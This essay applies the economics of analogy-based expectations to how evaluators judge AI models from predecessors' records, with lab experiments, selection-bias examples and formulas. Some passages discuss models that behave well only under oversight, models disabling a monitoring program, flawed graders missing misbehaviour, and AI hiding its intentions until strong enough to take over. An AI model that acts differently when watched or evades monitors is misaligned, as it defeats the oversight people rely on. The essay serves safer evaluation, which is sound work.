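The economists Eyster and Rabin proposed cursed equilibrium at about the same time as ABEE. It describes people who underestimate how much others' actions depend on their private information. For example, a buyer may not realise that a seller who gladly accepts a low price for a used car probably knows that something is wrong with it. A number χ between 0 and 1 measures the error, and the person expects

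χ × (average behaviour) + (1 − χ) × (true behaviour)

When χ is 0, the person makes no mistake. When χ is 1, cursed equilibrium is the same as an ABEE in which people's analogy classes match their own private information.

Values in between describe people who are only partly mistaken, and the degree can matter a lot. By the formula, an evaluator in the oversight example who has always kept oversight on would drop it only if χ were above about 0.79. Anyone with a moderately good idea of how models behave without oversight would keep it on, and there would be no cycle.

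Jehiel objects that intermediate values have no convincing explanation, because someone who knew the true behaviour well enough to include it in the formula would have no reason to use the average as well. *The partially cursed and the analogy-based expectation equilibrium* (2009) shows that the intermediate cases also correspond to an ABEE. But Jehiel points out that this requires a modified game whose classes don't match any feedback people would naturally receive.

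Esponda and Pouzo's *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) defines an equilibrium in which each person considers a limited set of theories, which may all be false, and comes to believe whichever fits the evidence best. If someone considers only theories in which behaviour is the same throughout each analogy class, the best-fitting theory predicts the average behaviour in each class. Esponda and Pouzo prove that the Berk-Nash equilibria are then exactly the analogy-based expectation equilibria.

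An evaluator with complete logs can therefore make the same mistake as one who knows only the overall rate. An evaluator who is certain that oversight doesn't affect behaviour will fit a single rate of misbehaviour to the logs, and more detailed data won't help until they consider another theory.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's case-based decision theory is about choosing an action in a new problem. As Jehiel describes it, a person considering an action recalls past cases in which someone took it, multiplies the value of each result by how similar the case is to the present one, and adds up the products. Suppose an evaluator is considering releasing a model without oversight and remembers three such releases. Two went well (+1 each), but those models were only slightly similar to the new one (0.2 each). The other went badly (−1), and that model was very similar (0.9). The total is −0.5, which counts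 against the release. An evaluator who put all three in one class would see two successes and one failure.

Similarity in case-based theory is a matter of degree, whereas two situations in ABEE are either in the same class or not. Case-based theory also seems to fit an evaluator facing a new model better, because ABEE assumes that people have accumulated a lot of data and that behaviour has settled down, while developers release new models every few months. ABEE probably applies better to long-standing practices, such as a rule about when to use oversight, than to the first verdict on an unfamiliar model.

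Fryer and Jackson's 2008 work studies how people sort their experience into categories. According to Jehiel, they used the trade-off between bias and variance to explain discrimination in settings where people don't react strategically to one another. Their approach could help explain why an evaluator groups rarely seen models together, but it would not produce the oversight cycle, which arises because the evaluator's beliefs change the data.

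### Where do the classes come from?

Most research on ABEE assumes a set of classes, as *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) notes. Jehiel and Mohlin instead derive the classes from the bias-variance trade-off. They start with a measure of the distance between situations. People group situations that are close together, and a rare situation must be grouped with more others than a common one to give a reliable average. An AI evaluator might put a model's behaviour in everyday chat in its own class, but group its behaviour in rare emergencies with loosely related cases.

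On this account, coarse classes disappear as data accumulate. *Cross-Validation Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar result for players who use noisy samples to choose among several partitions. If every player can choose a partition that separates all the cases, play approaches a Nash equilibrium as the noise disappears. Better data would then eventually correct the oversight evaluator's mistake, as long as some of the data came from episodes without oversight.

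Jehiel and Weber's *Calibrated Clustering and Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium* (2023) assumes that people can keep only a fixed number of classes in mind, so more data does not solve the problem. People assign each game to the class whose average behaviour is closest to the behaviour seen in that game. The *Review of Economic Studies* published the final version as *Endogenous clustering and analogy-based expectation equilibrium* (2026).

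Jehiel and Weber's method resembles *k*-means clustering, a common way of sorting data into groups, except that the sorting changes the data. They give the example of an employer who can keep only two categories of worker in mind. Some workers always work hard, some always shirk, and a few work hard only if they expect the employer to check on them. If the employer groups these few with the shirkers, she checks on them and they work hard. Their record now looks like the hard workers', so she moves them to that group and stops checking. They then start to shirk, and their record looks like the shirkers' again.

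No single way of grouping the workers can last, so Jehiel and Weber call such groupings self-repelling. In the steady state, some employers group the workers one way and some the other, even though they all see the same data. Evaluators might similarly disagree about a model that behaves well only under oversight, with some citing its record to group it with safe models and others citing the same record to group it with unsafe ones.

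Other groupings are self-attractive, meaning that people's behaviour keeps them in place. Jehiel and Weber consider games in which each player wants to choose a number close to both some true value and the other player's choice. When matching the other player matters enough, almost any grouping of the games can be self-attractive, because people who expect similar behaviour across a group of games behave similarly across it, which confirms the grouping.

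Coarse classes might also survive because they are useful. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2020) finds that people who think in coarse classes can do well because their beliefs let them cooperate more, and that they can coexist with fully rational people. It is less clear that this applies to evaluators. Developers may prefer an evaluator whose methods are quick and cheap, even if its mistakes harm other people.

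### Can the theory explain too much?

*Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium* (2022) objects that ABEE provides no specific way to choose the classes. Its example is the centipede game, in which two players alternate turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger part of a growing pot, which ends the game, or passes. Standard theory predicts that the first player takes the money immediately, because the player with the last turn would take it, so the other player should take it one turn earlier, and so on back to the start.

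Under ABEE, players can keep passing until near the end. If each knows only how often the other passes overall, and that is most of the time, passing looks worthwhile. But many other partitions can also explain why people pass, so we learn little from their passing about which classes they use. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022) proposes another partition, which matches none of those Jehiel and Koessler had suggested.

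Someone who chooses the class after learning the verdict could likewise explain almost any verdict on an AI model. For example, an evaluator might release only models they expect to misbehave in fewer than 10% of Li and colleagues' scenarios. Putting GPT-5.5 in a class with GPT-5.1 would explain a decision to release it, and putting it in a class with the two Gemini models would explain a decision to hold it back.

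Jehiel replies that in a standard model economists also have to decide what each player knows, and that the application should guide both choices. His reply is most convincing for coarse feedback, because a researcher can look up which statistics people received, and weaker for salience, where the classes are in people's heads.

Once the classes are fixed, ABEE makes definite predictions. With the costs in the oversight example, it predicts that an evaluator who receives only the overall rate will not keep oversight on permanently. If real evaluators in that position kept it on for years, either the theory or the assumed classes would be wrong. In an experiment, researchers can fix the classes in advance by choosing which averages to show people.

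## Do people pool evidence in this way?

Experiments suggest that many people form expectations from averages, though often less completely than the analogy-based theory predicts. They are most likely to do so when detailed figures are missing or hard to read. None of the experiments below asked participants to judge an AI model. Jehiel co-authored the four main studies, so replications by other teams would be useful.

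### One average or several

In the most direct test, *Feedback spillover and analogy-based expectations*, Huck, Jehiel and Rutter (2011) had people play more than one game repeatedly and varied what they could learn about their opponents' past choices. Sometimes players saw only how often opponents had chosen each action across all the games combined. At other times they could see the frequencies for each game separately, and how easy this information was to use also varied.

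When feedback was combined across games, behaviour settled into an ABEE. Even players who had the figures for each game sometimes ended up there, and sometimes reached the Nash equilibrium that correct expectations would produce, depending on how accessible the figures were. An earlier version of the study, *Learning spillover and analogy-based expectations*, suggests that players who couldn't easily look up one game at a time got a more immediate impression of the overall distribution.

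Players might also have carried a habit from one game to the other without thinking about averages. That would link the games too, but it wouldn't obviously explain why the layout of the feedback mattered.

If evaluators are like these players, publishing separate rates of misbehaviour with and without oversight may not be enough. Evaluators might still act on the overall rate if a developer puts it in the summary and the separate rates in an appendix.

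But people don't always start with coarse averages. Danz, Jehiel and Huck (2016), in *Public Statistics and Private Experience*, used a take-or-pass game, which resembles the centipede game. Players without public information seemed to keep fairly detailed statistics on their own past opponents. Once they also had public statistics, they used those even when their own were more precise, except when the stakes were very high. When the public statistics were more precise, players used them even then.

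This fits ABEE if the published figures determine people's classes, but it fits poorly with the idea that people choose coarse classes because detailed ones are too hard to learn. Alternatively, players may have trusted the public figures because these covered more games than any one person had played. That could be sensible, since a rough record of many opponents may be a better guide than a precise record of a few.

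### Investors who see only the chosen projects

An average can also mislead because some cases are missing from it. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, tested this with 192 people in a Berlin laboratory, 48 in each of four groups. Participants decided whether to invest in projects that succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22. In the later rounds, investing cost €1 and a success paid €3.40, so investing was worthwhile if the chance of success was above about 29%.

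Participants knew these rules but saw only one of the three dice. If it showed *s*, the chance of success was

(*s*² − *s*) / 200

This is 28% for an 8 and 36% for a 9, so someone who cares only about average earnings should invest on a 9 or a 10, which happens 20% of the time.

Participants also had a chart of past projects, sorted by the number on their own die. In the main group, the chart contained only projects that two other people, who had each looked at a different die, had chosen to invest in. If those two invested whenever their own die showed 6 or more, 30% of the projects in the chart where the participant's die showed a 6 would have succeeded, although the true chance with a 6 is 15%. The rate in the chart would be higher because the other investors had removed many of the bad projects, using information that the participant couldn't see.

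Someone who took the chart at face value would therefore invest on a 6, and if everyone did so, they would keep producing the same misleading chart. The other three groups changed what went into it:

| Projects in the chart | Correct rate of investment | Prediction if people trust the chart fully | Observed rate, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every project | 20% | 20% | 28% |
| Only those chosen by people who saw other dice | 20% | 50% | 36% |
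| The same, but one of the investors is a robot that picks only successes | 20% | 58% | 42% |
| Only those chosen by people who saw the same die | 20% | 20% | 29% |

The groups rank in roughly the predicted order, but the differences between them are much smaller than predicted. Seeing only chosen projects raised investment by 8 percentage points, about a quarter of the 30 points that complete trust in the chart would produce. It seems that either people combined the chart with what they knew about the dice, or some relied on the chart and others on what they knew about the dice. In a further treatment, Barron and colleagues did not explain how the dice determined success, and people invested even more.

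Participants also invested too often when the chart showed every project, so missing projects were not the only cause. Risk-seeking is an unlikely explanation, because fewer than 15% of participants were risk-seeking in a separate task. Some may have enjoyed investing, which could explain why all four groups invested more than 20% of the time. But it would explain the differences between groups only if the chart also changed how much people enjoyed investing.

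The robot chose perfectly, and the people who learned from its choices did worse. This is relevant to AI developers that choose which models to release. If a developer gets better at holding back bad models, its released models will have a better record, but an evaluator who relies on that record may become more overconfident about a model that hasn't been through the same selection.

This problem goes away if earlier investors looked at the same die as the participant, as the last row of the table shows. Those investors had no hidden information, so the projects in the chart with a given number succeeded as often as any others with that number. An outside evaluator would similarly be safer relying on a record of released models if the developer had decided which models to release using only test results the evaluator could also see.

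### The same choices with known odds

The Berlin experiment can't show what any one person believed, because somebody who invests a lot may be optimistic or may just like investing. Barron and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment online with 1,000 people divided among nine treatments. Each person made the dice decision once, with a separate choice for each number the die might show. They then made almost the same decision twice more with stated odds, once with the true odds and once with the odds that somebody who trusted the record completely would believe.

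This gives a simple measure of each person's beliefs. Let *I* be how many of the ten numbers a person invests on in the original task, *B* how many with the true odds and *N* how many with the misleading odds. The score is

(*N* − *I*) / (*N* − *B*)

A score of 1 means the person acted as if they knew the true odds, and 0 means they acted as if they believed the record. Someone who invests on two numbers with the true odds, five with the misleading odds and four in the original task scores one third.

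In the main treatment, which had about 200 participants, the average score was −0.09. About 54% made exactly as many investments as they did with the misleading odds, and 83% made more than they did with the true ones. These online participants seem to have trusted the record much more than the Berlin participants did. That may be because they decided only once and typically spent about 10 minutes on the whole study, whereas the Berlin participants had 20 rounds and up to 90 minutes.

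But the online results probably overstate the effect of the record. A quarter of participants invested more than they did with the misleading odds, which trust in the record cannot explain. People who had no record also invested too much. Some of them may have been unsure what to do and invested on about half of the numbers.

To test whether the error was only a habit of choosing about half of the numbers, Barron and colleagues lowered the required total from 22 to 17. Investing on more than half of the numbers was then correct, so that habit would have led to too little investment. Most people with access to the record still invested more than they did with the true odds, so the habit doesn't fully explain the error. However, the average score was 0.26, which is noticeably closer to the correct one.

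Making the problem easier by using two dice instead of three helped somewhat, raising the average score to 0.27. One group first read leading questions meant to help them notice the error, and another got a second table showing how many projects earlier investors had chosen, but neither group relied less on the misleading record.

That suggests a note saying that the developer never released some of its models may do little to correct how evaluators read its track record. Publishing the shelved models' results would probably help more, because evaluators would no longer have to work out how leaving them out changes the average. The Berlin group that saw every project did invest less, although it still invested too much.

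According to Barron and colleagues, earlier experiments by other teams on committee decisions and on people who get their news from like-minded sources also found that participants mistakenly treated selected information as representative.

### Trusting someone who has not lied yet

People can also go wrong when they know how often bad behaviour happens overall but not when it tends to happen. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2020) had 417 people, mostly Paris undergraduates, play a game between a sender and a receiver. In each of 20 periods, the sender knew whether a hidden number was 0 or 1 and sent a true or false message about it. The receiver then chose a number between 0 and 1 and earned more the closer it was to the hidden number. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other.

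One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more when the receiver was wrong. Receivers knew how common the computers were and that human senders lied half the time on average, but in most versions they didn't know what the human senders wanted.

A receiver who expects human senders to lie half of the time in every period will become more trusting after each true message. At the start, the chance of a lie seems to be 40%. After four true messages, the chance that the sender is human seems to be

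(0.8 × 0.5⁴) / (0.8 × 0.5⁴ + 0.2) = 20%

so the chance of a lie in the fifth period seems to be only 10%. A human sender who understands this will tell the truth four times and then lie when it counts most.

Senders did this 28% of the time, compared with the 14% that standard theory predicts. Those who did earned an average of 361 points over the first five periods, compared with 292 for those who lied sooner. By the fifth period, a sender who had not yet lied had about a 50% chance of lying, but receivers on average acted as if the chance were about 29%.

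Ettinger and Jehiel explain the results with a version of ABEE in which a quarter of players are fully rational and the rest know only averages. They chose this share to match the senders' behaviour, so its match with the 28% does not test the theory. The receivers' behaviour is a better test. Among receivers who had seen four true messages, 24% became warier in the fifth period, as rational players should, and 57% did not. The remaining 19% followed neither pattern.

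Changing the game gives a more mixed picture. The table compares how often senders used the tactic with the two predictions:

| Version of the game | Standard theory | ABEE, a quarter of players rational | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 27% | 28% |
| One sender in ten is a computer | 7.5% | 27% | 25% |
| Fifth period counts ten times as much | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| Receivers know what senders want | 14% | 27% | 19% |
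| Game ends after the fifth period | 14% | 27% | 5% |

ABEE predicts behaviour much better when there are fewer computers. When the fifth period counts for more, standard theory predicts the senders' behaviour almost exactly. It still fails for receivers, because it predicts that all of them will become warier in that period and only 30% did. Neither theory predicts behaviour well when the game ends after five periods. Senders in that version seem to have lied more or less at random, which would produce the tactic about 3% of the time.

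Experience also reduced the error. In the last two rounds of the original version, 30% of receivers who had met a sender using this tactic became warier in the fifth period, compared with 3% of those who hadn't. When receivers knew what senders wanted, the tactic earned senders no more than other tactics after the second round.

The players pooled only some of the evidence. After a single lie, they knew that the sender was human and, on average, acted as if the chance of another lie was about 48%, close to the correct figure. They could update their beliefs about one sender and still miss that human senders were more likely to lie at a particular time. An evaluator might likewise react sensibly to a new model's first failure but wrongly assume that it is equally likely to fail under all conditions.

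### Across situations or across models

Most of these experiments are about generalising from one situation to another. Players in the multi-game experiment carried expectations from game to game, and many receivers in Paris expected the same rate of lying in every period. The closest equivalent for an evaluator is assuming that a model will behave the same way in coding tasks as in customer service. People could make that mistake about a model they had tested for years, so these experiments provide little evidence of how much they would rely on its predecessors.

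The investment experiments are closer to this case, because participants used old projects to judge a new one. But the dice never changed, so the old projects would have been good evidence if the chart had included all of them. AI models differ from one another even when the record includes all of them, and their developers keep changing how they train them. The experiments therefore show that people overlook missing cases, but they don't show whether people give too much weight to predecessors that differ from the new model.

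Evaluators might instead give predecessors too little weight. Someone who has just watched a new model fail twice in five tests may forget that thousands of tests of similar models went well. Partial pooling would correct that mistake too, so evaluators who depart from it aren't necessarily pooling too much.

### Would professional evaluators do better?

Professional evaluators have some advantages over the participants in these experiments. They have more time, they work in teams, and many know enough statistics to ask which cases are missing. They also know what developers want, and in the Paris experiment similar knowledge helped receivers learn.

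But expertise may not be enough. Barron and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Koehler and Mercer of investment companies that advertise only their best-performing funds. Neither experts nor novices allowed for this selection. An AI evaluator also faces a much harder problem than participants in the three-dice experiment, most of whom failed to work out the right answer even though they could have used a known rule.

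Evaluators also have fewer chances to learn from their mistakes than the Paris receivers, who found out after every period whether the message was true. An evaluator who approves a model may never learn about harm that nobody reports, and one who rejects a model usually won't find out how it would have behaved in use.

### What an experiment on evaluators would need

Researchers could test this directly by giving professional evaluators the records of some earlier models and a few results from a new one, then asking them to estimate the new model's failure rate and say whether they would release it. To measure how much the evaluators pool, the researchers should vary how much the earlier models differ while keeping their combined record the same. Suppose again that five predecessors failed 100 of 5,000 tests altogether. Some evaluators would see 20 failures in 1,000 tests for each model,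 and others would see 3, 6, 13, 26 and 52 failures.

If the new model then fails 6 of 100 tests, partial pooling gives an estimate of about 4.7% for evaluators who see the varied records. Those who see five identical records should give an estimate much closer to 2%. Evaluators who look only at the predecessors' total will answer about 2% in both cases, and those who ignore the predecessors will answer about 6% in both.

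Several other things would need to change independently:

- **Task and model.** Some evaluators should predict a familiar model's behaviour on a new task, and others a new model's behaviour on a familiar task. Otherwise, the results would mix the two kinds of generalising.
- **Names.** The same record could come from models that share the new model's family name or from models that don't, with identical information about how their developers trained them. Any difference in the estimates would then come from the name.
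- **Missing models.** Some evaluators should see every model the developer trained, and others only the ones it released.
- **Layout.** The results for each condition could appear beside the total or several pages later.
- **Feedback.** Some evaluators should learn how each model behaved after release before judging the next.

The researchers would also have to separate beliefs from caution, since an evaluator may hold back a model they think is probably safe. As in the online investment experiment, they could ask each evaluator to make the same release decision again with a stated failure rate. This would also let them compare each person's two decisions, which matters because there may not be enough professional evaluators to fill many separate groups.

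## When does pooling mislead about a model that does not adapt to its evaluators?

Pooling misleads an evaluator when earlier models' average failure rate differs from the new model's own rate. Suppose predecessor *i* fails at rate *r*ᵢ and supplies a share *w*ᵢ of the record. If the new model's true rate is *r*, an evaluator who pools completely makes an error of

Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ − *r*

A negative error makes the evaluator too trusting, and a positive one makes them too fearful. If the predecessors failed 2% of the time on average, the evaluator will underestimate the new model's failure rate by 4 percentage points if it is actually 6%, and overestimate it by 1.5 points if it is actually 0.5%.

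Running more tests on the same predecessors makes their average more precise but does not close this gap. Under partial pooling, however, if the old record counts as much as *m* tests, then *n* tests of the new model shrink the expected error to *m*/(*m* + *n*) of its original size. If *m* is 50, then 100 new tests cut a 4-point error to 1.3 points.

Evaluators have to pool to some extent because, as Jehiel notes, nobody meets exactly the same situation twice. Pooling can mislead them even about a model that does not adapt, meaning one that behaves the same way in the same conditions whatever its evaluators believe. The errors then come from which models the record covers, how capable those models were, how people used them and how evaluators tested them.

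### A record of released models only

Only released models build up a record of use, and developers try to release only good ones. Suppose half of a developer's candidate models fail 1% of the time and half fail 10% of the time. Screening passes all of the good candidates and a fifth of the bad ones. Out of 100 candidates, the developer releases 50 good models and 10 bad ones. The released models fail 2.5% of the time on average, compared with 5.5% for all 100 candidates.

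The 2.5% figure is a fair average for models that have passed the same screening, although no single model fails at that rate. It is 3 points too low for unscreened candidates. If an unscreened candidate passes 20 tests in a row, there is still a 13% chance that it is one of the bad ones, but an evaluator who assumes that bad models are as rare among candidates as among released models will put the chance at 3%.

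A good record can also lead a developer to drop the screening that produced it. Suppose the developer sees the 2.5% average, concludes that its models are generally safe and stops screening. New releases then fail 5.5% of the time on average. If the record contains ten screened models and each model counts equally, adding five unscreened ones raises the average only to about 3.5%, so the latest models still look safer than they are.

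Jehiel (2018), in *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias*, shows how selection can go on misleading people even in a steady state. Each investor in his model forms an impression of a project, looks up past projects that give the same impression, and invests if their average return was higher than the cost. As in the Berlin experiment, the record leaves out the projects that investors turned down, so every project in it first had to impress somebody else, who may have noticed different things about it. The investor therefore learns

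E(return | my impression is *a*, and another investor's was good enough to invest)

when the figure that matters is E(return | my impression is *a*). If better impressions go with better returns, the average in the record is never lower than the true one, so investors are too optimistic and invest too often.

Jehiel illustrates this with new businesses, half of them lucrative and half poor. A lucrative business is equally likely to look good or medium to an investor, and a poor one is equally likely to look medium or bad. Investors form their impressions independently. As an invented example, say a lucrative business earns $100, a poor one earns nothing, and opening either costs $60. A medium-looking business then earns $50 on average, so an investor who knew the odds would open only good-looking ones.

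If everyone else does that, the record contains only lucrative businesses. Half of them look medium to a newcomer, who concludes that medium-looking businesses always succeed. If everybody relies on the record, some poor businesses open too, which makes the record less misleading. Medium-looking businesses in it then earn about $67 on average instead of $100, but that is still enough to persuade people to open them at an expected loss of $10.

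People who rely on the record therefore do worse when others choose well, as they did in the Berlin experiment with the robot investor. Jehiel proves that the more investors know the true odds, the more the others overinvest. The same thing happens with the developer's candidates:

| Bad candidates that pass screening | Average failure rate of released models | Error about an unscreened candidate |
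|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% | −4.1 points |
| 20% | 2.5% | −3.0 points |
| 50% | 4.0% | −1.5 points |
| All | 5.5% | None |

Users are much better off with the models in the top row, so this is no argument for weaker screening. The developer with the best record has the most to lose by treating that record as a reason to screen less. In an online appendix, Jehiel sketches a similar cycle among entrepreneurs, in which more people start businesses after seeing a well-chosen generation of businesses than after seeing a poorly chosen one.

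In a simplified version of the model, the bias is largest for middling impressions. Very good or very bad impressions are informative enough that selection matters little. An evaluator who gets mixed results from a new model is probably the most likely to be misled by a record of released models.

The best remedy is a record of every candidate, including those the developer rejected. If those results are missing, an evaluator who knows the pass rates can still correct the average. If one bad candidate in five passes, the 10 bad releases represent 50 bad candidates, and the average is 5.5% again. This correction fails if screening catches every bad candidate, because the record then contains no bad models to count.

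### New tools, longer tasks and more autonomy

A model can also fail more often than the record suggests because people use it differently from its predecessors. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of taking a harmful action at each step of a task. If the steps are independent, it will take at least one harmful action in about 2% of 20-step tasks and 39% of 500-step tasks. If the predecessors were used for short tasks, an evaluator who recorded failures per task would badly underestimate the danger of longer ones. Recording failures per step would solve this particular problem.

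More autonomy can have a similar effect. If staff approve each action and stop nine out of ten harmful ones, removing the approval step makes harm ten times as common, although the model is no worse. New tools are harder to adjust for because they make new actions possible. A model that has never had access to a payment system has no record of using one.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a deployed model can encounter incentives, tools and combinations of components that no benchmark covered. It adds that such gaps are a reason for more testing but do not show that the model has a hidden capability.

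Developers don't always control these changes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, considers the case where someone outside a company finds a way to get much more capability from its models using only ordinary access. Models already on the market would suddenly give users everywhere capabilities that nobody had tested for safety.

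Engineers call an argument from a product's service history "proven in use". Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, explain that such arguments are needed when a product moves to an environment it was not designed for. They quote the railway standard EN 50129, which for the two most demanding safety levels recommends a million hours of operation, at least two years of experience with different equipment, and detailed records of even minor changes.

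A chatbot that a million people each use for an hour a day would reach a million hours of use on its first day. The requirements for varied equipment and documented changes would be harder to meet, and they matter more to whether the record applies to a new use.

A longer record from the old conditions raises confidence only up to a limit. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate how confident an evaluator can be that a driverless car will fail in summer at most once in a thousand driving situations. With 200 failure-free summer situations, their worst-case method gives 84.4% confidence with no winter record and 89.9% with a thousand failure-free winter situations. More winter driving adds very little, because the limit depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand, including how likely summer was to be no worse than winter.

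When a new model will be used differently from its predecessors, the best remedy is to try it under the new conditions while limiting what it can do. An evaluator could let the model prepare payments for staff to approve before allowing it to make any itself. New tests may be unnecessary if familiar tasks have just become more common. If predecessors failed 1% of short tasks and 8% of long ones, and half of the new model's tasks will be long, the evaluator can predict a 4.5% failure rate from the old record, provided the new model is otherwise similar.

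### The same flawed test for every model

Good results from five predecessors are much weaker evidence than they seem if evaluators used the same flawed test on all of them. Suppose an automated grader checks only a model's final answers, not its actions along the way, and so catches just 30% of misbehaviour. Five models that each misbehave in 5% of runs will all appear to do so in 1.5%, and their results will agree because the same flaw affects each one.

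A standard formula shows how much the five results are worth. If the errors in *n* results all have the same variance and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent results. With five results and a correlation of 0.8, this is 5/4.2, or about 1.2. A hundred predecessors would be worth about 1.25, and no number of them could be worth more than that. But a result from an equally accurate test with unrelated errors would count as one full result, raising the total from 1.2 to 2.2.

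Testing the new model with the same grader won't expose the problem. If the model misbehaves in 10% of runs, the grader will report 3%. The evaluator will rightly conclude that the new model misbehaves twice as often as the old ones, because the grader's flaw affects them all equally. But an evaluator who releases any model with a measured rate below 4% will release this one.

Evaluators who don't know how to bring out a capability are another source of shared error. Barnett and Thiergart warn that such evaluators may wrongly conclude that a model lacks the capability. The evaluators may then repeat the mistake with every model they test. Barnett and Thiergart also describe proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler substitutes for a dangerous task. Failing the proxy is reassuring only if a model that fails it can't succeed at the dangerous task by another route. If it can, even a long series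 of failures on the proxy is weak evidence that models can't do the dangerous task.

The best remedy is to test at least one old model again with a method likely to make different mistakes, such as having people read the full logs from a sample of its runs. If they find misbehaviour in 5% of runs and the grader found it in only 1.5%, the evaluator has reason to roughly triple the other models' rates too. That correction assumes the grader misses about the same share of misbehaviour in each model, so checking two or three models would be better than checking one.

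### Rates that change as models become more capable

An average ignores the order of the models, so it is too low when misbehaviour increases with capability. Fitting a trend would correct this, as long as the trend continued.

Predecessors' rates of harm can fail to predict the next model's when harm requires both an attempt and the ability to succeed. Suppose three predecessors each tried to disable a monitoring program in 5% of runs and always failed, so all three have a harm rate of zero. If the next model tries equally often but succeeds in 60% of its attempts, it will disable the program in 3% of runs. An evaluator who had recorded the failed attempts would have had a warning.

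Barnett and Thiergart describe how developers try to anticipate such changes by looking for precursor capabilities, which should appear before the dangerous one, and taking precautions if a model shows them. This works only if the precursors do come first, and early enough for evaluators to notice. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart argued that neither assumption could be rigorously justified, since the precursor and the dangerous capability might arise together from the same improvement. Forecasters could earn trust by building a track record of good predictions, but they may have few generations of models to predict before the dangerous ones arrive.

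The best remedy is to record attempts separately from successes, fit trends to both and allow for a wide range of outcomes. The evaluator then needs to test the new model most thoroughly wherever a modest gain in capability would make a new kind of harm possible.

### Can weaker systems tell us about much stronger ones?

Google DeepMind bases its safety strategy partly on the assumption of approximate continuity. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, general capabilities should rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, though perhaps very quickly in calendar time. If so, developers can prepare for the improvements they foresee rather than for arbitrarily powerful systems. Occasional surprises are acceptable if they affect only narrow capabilities and don't take a model from complete failure to reliable success in one step.

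Much of the supporting evidence comes from benchmarks. In one cited study, predictions of scores on broad sets of tasks for models trained with ten times as much computing power were off by up to 20 percentage points. In another, predictions of the average error on 17 tasks were within 1 point. Scores on single tasks sometimes jump sharply, but Google DeepMind's researchers found only a few jumps from chance level to above 90%. The two they describe, one for GPT-3 and one for GPT-4, came with a roughly tenfold or greater increase in computing power.

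This evidence supports continuity in general capabilities better than it supports any particular safety decision, because an error of 20 points could easily change whether a model passes. Some jumps also look smooth if researchers use a finer measure, such as how close each answer was to being right. But according to the document, this may be hindsight, since people usually care whether the model can do the whole task.

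More recently, GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into AISI's Zero Energy network, but GPT-6 Astra did so in every run it finished. Google DeepMind considers such jumps rare. This one concerns a single narrow task, though, and would be compatible with approximate continuity if Astra's training used far more computing power or better methods.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that weaker systems are not a safe guide to stronger ones, even if progress is smooth. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* distinguishes between the time before AI is powerful enough to kill everyone and the time after. Developers must make AI safe using evidence from before, and it must still be safe afterwards. The book's online supplement, which a reader quotes in the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, compares this to choosing a co-worker as dictator of a country. Making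 him the mock dictator of a town first would be a poor test, because he couldn't command an army and the townspeople could still stop him.

Researchers could try to simulate the later conditions in a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that judging whether a simulation is close enough would require a theory of how the AI thinks and how its thinking changes as it becomes more capable. The first real test of that theory would come when a mistake could be fatal.

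*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a post on LessWrong, objects that there will be no single moment when everything changes. Developers release a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and trusted with somewhat more, so evaluators only have to generalise from existing models to the next one. If harmful tendencies grew, people would see increasingly serious failures long before one killed everyone. The reviewer admits that people might explain those failures away, but thinks they would have to miss many chances rather than one. The reviewer also accepts that much stronger systems might require a completely different approach, but says they would then probably take longer to arrive.

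One commenter replies that moving gradually from survivable failures to fatal ones doesn't remove the need to generalise from one to the other. Another answers that needing to generalise doesn't mean the generalisation is likely to fail, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A third accepts that failures are growing but complains that developers patch each one without dealing with the underlying problem.

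According to a review in Lawfare, the book's central thesis is unproven, partly because nobody has settled what will happen before the first superhuman system. Some of the dispute is about AI systems that would hide their intentions until they were strong enough to succeed. But a stronger model could also do something new without any deception, because it had never had the option before.

Google DeepMind's evidence is about capabilities, but behaviour can change abruptly even when capabilities grow smoothly, because a small gain may make a new action possible. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons why tests of weaker systems can't settle how a much stronger one will behave, but they don't show that such tests usually mislead. The most important question for an evaluator is whether people could survive and learn from a failure of the next model. If so, small steps let evaluators correct a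 mistaken forecast before going further. Otherwise, a smooth trend is not enough to justify the next step.

### One bad predecessor

Pooling can also lead evaluators to reject a model that is safer than all its predecessors. Suppose four predecessors failed 2% of the time and a fifth failed 27% of the time because its developer had rewarded the wrong behaviour in training. The developer then corrected the reward, and the successor fails only 1% of the time. The five old models average 7%, so an evaluator who relies on that average and accepts a failure rate of at most 5% rejects the successor.

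The error is larger still if evaluators tested the bad model more than the others. If they tested each of the other four models 1,000 times and the bad one 6,000 times to find out what was wrong, the overall failure rate is 17%. If the successor then fails only once in 100 tests, adding those tests to the old 10,000 lowers the rate only to 16.8%.

An incident database can have the same effect, because it records failures and leaves out uneventful uses. Jehiel cites a similar bias in research on schooling. Successful children tend to move away from poor neighbourhoods, so people who look only at those who remain may underestimate the value of education.

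Partial pooling handles this case well. When one model in five is so different from the rest, the old record is weak evidence about the next model. If the evaluator gives each predecessor equal weight, the record counts as only about four tests, and the successor's estimated failure rate is about 1.2%. The evaluator can also be practically certain that the successor does not share the old fault, because a model that failed 27% of the time would almost never fail just once in 100 tests.

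Rejecting the successor also does harm, because people who keep using one of the models that fail 2% of the time will have about 10,000 more failures per million uses than they would with the new one. Evaluators are also unlikely to correct the mistake, because a rejected model builds no record of use.

Caution would be more reasonable if the bad predecessor had caused a disaster once in 100,000 uses. A hundred tests can't rule out such a rare fault, so the evaluator would need to know what caused the disaster and whether the developer had removed the cause.

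## What changes when a model can adapt to an evaluator who pools?

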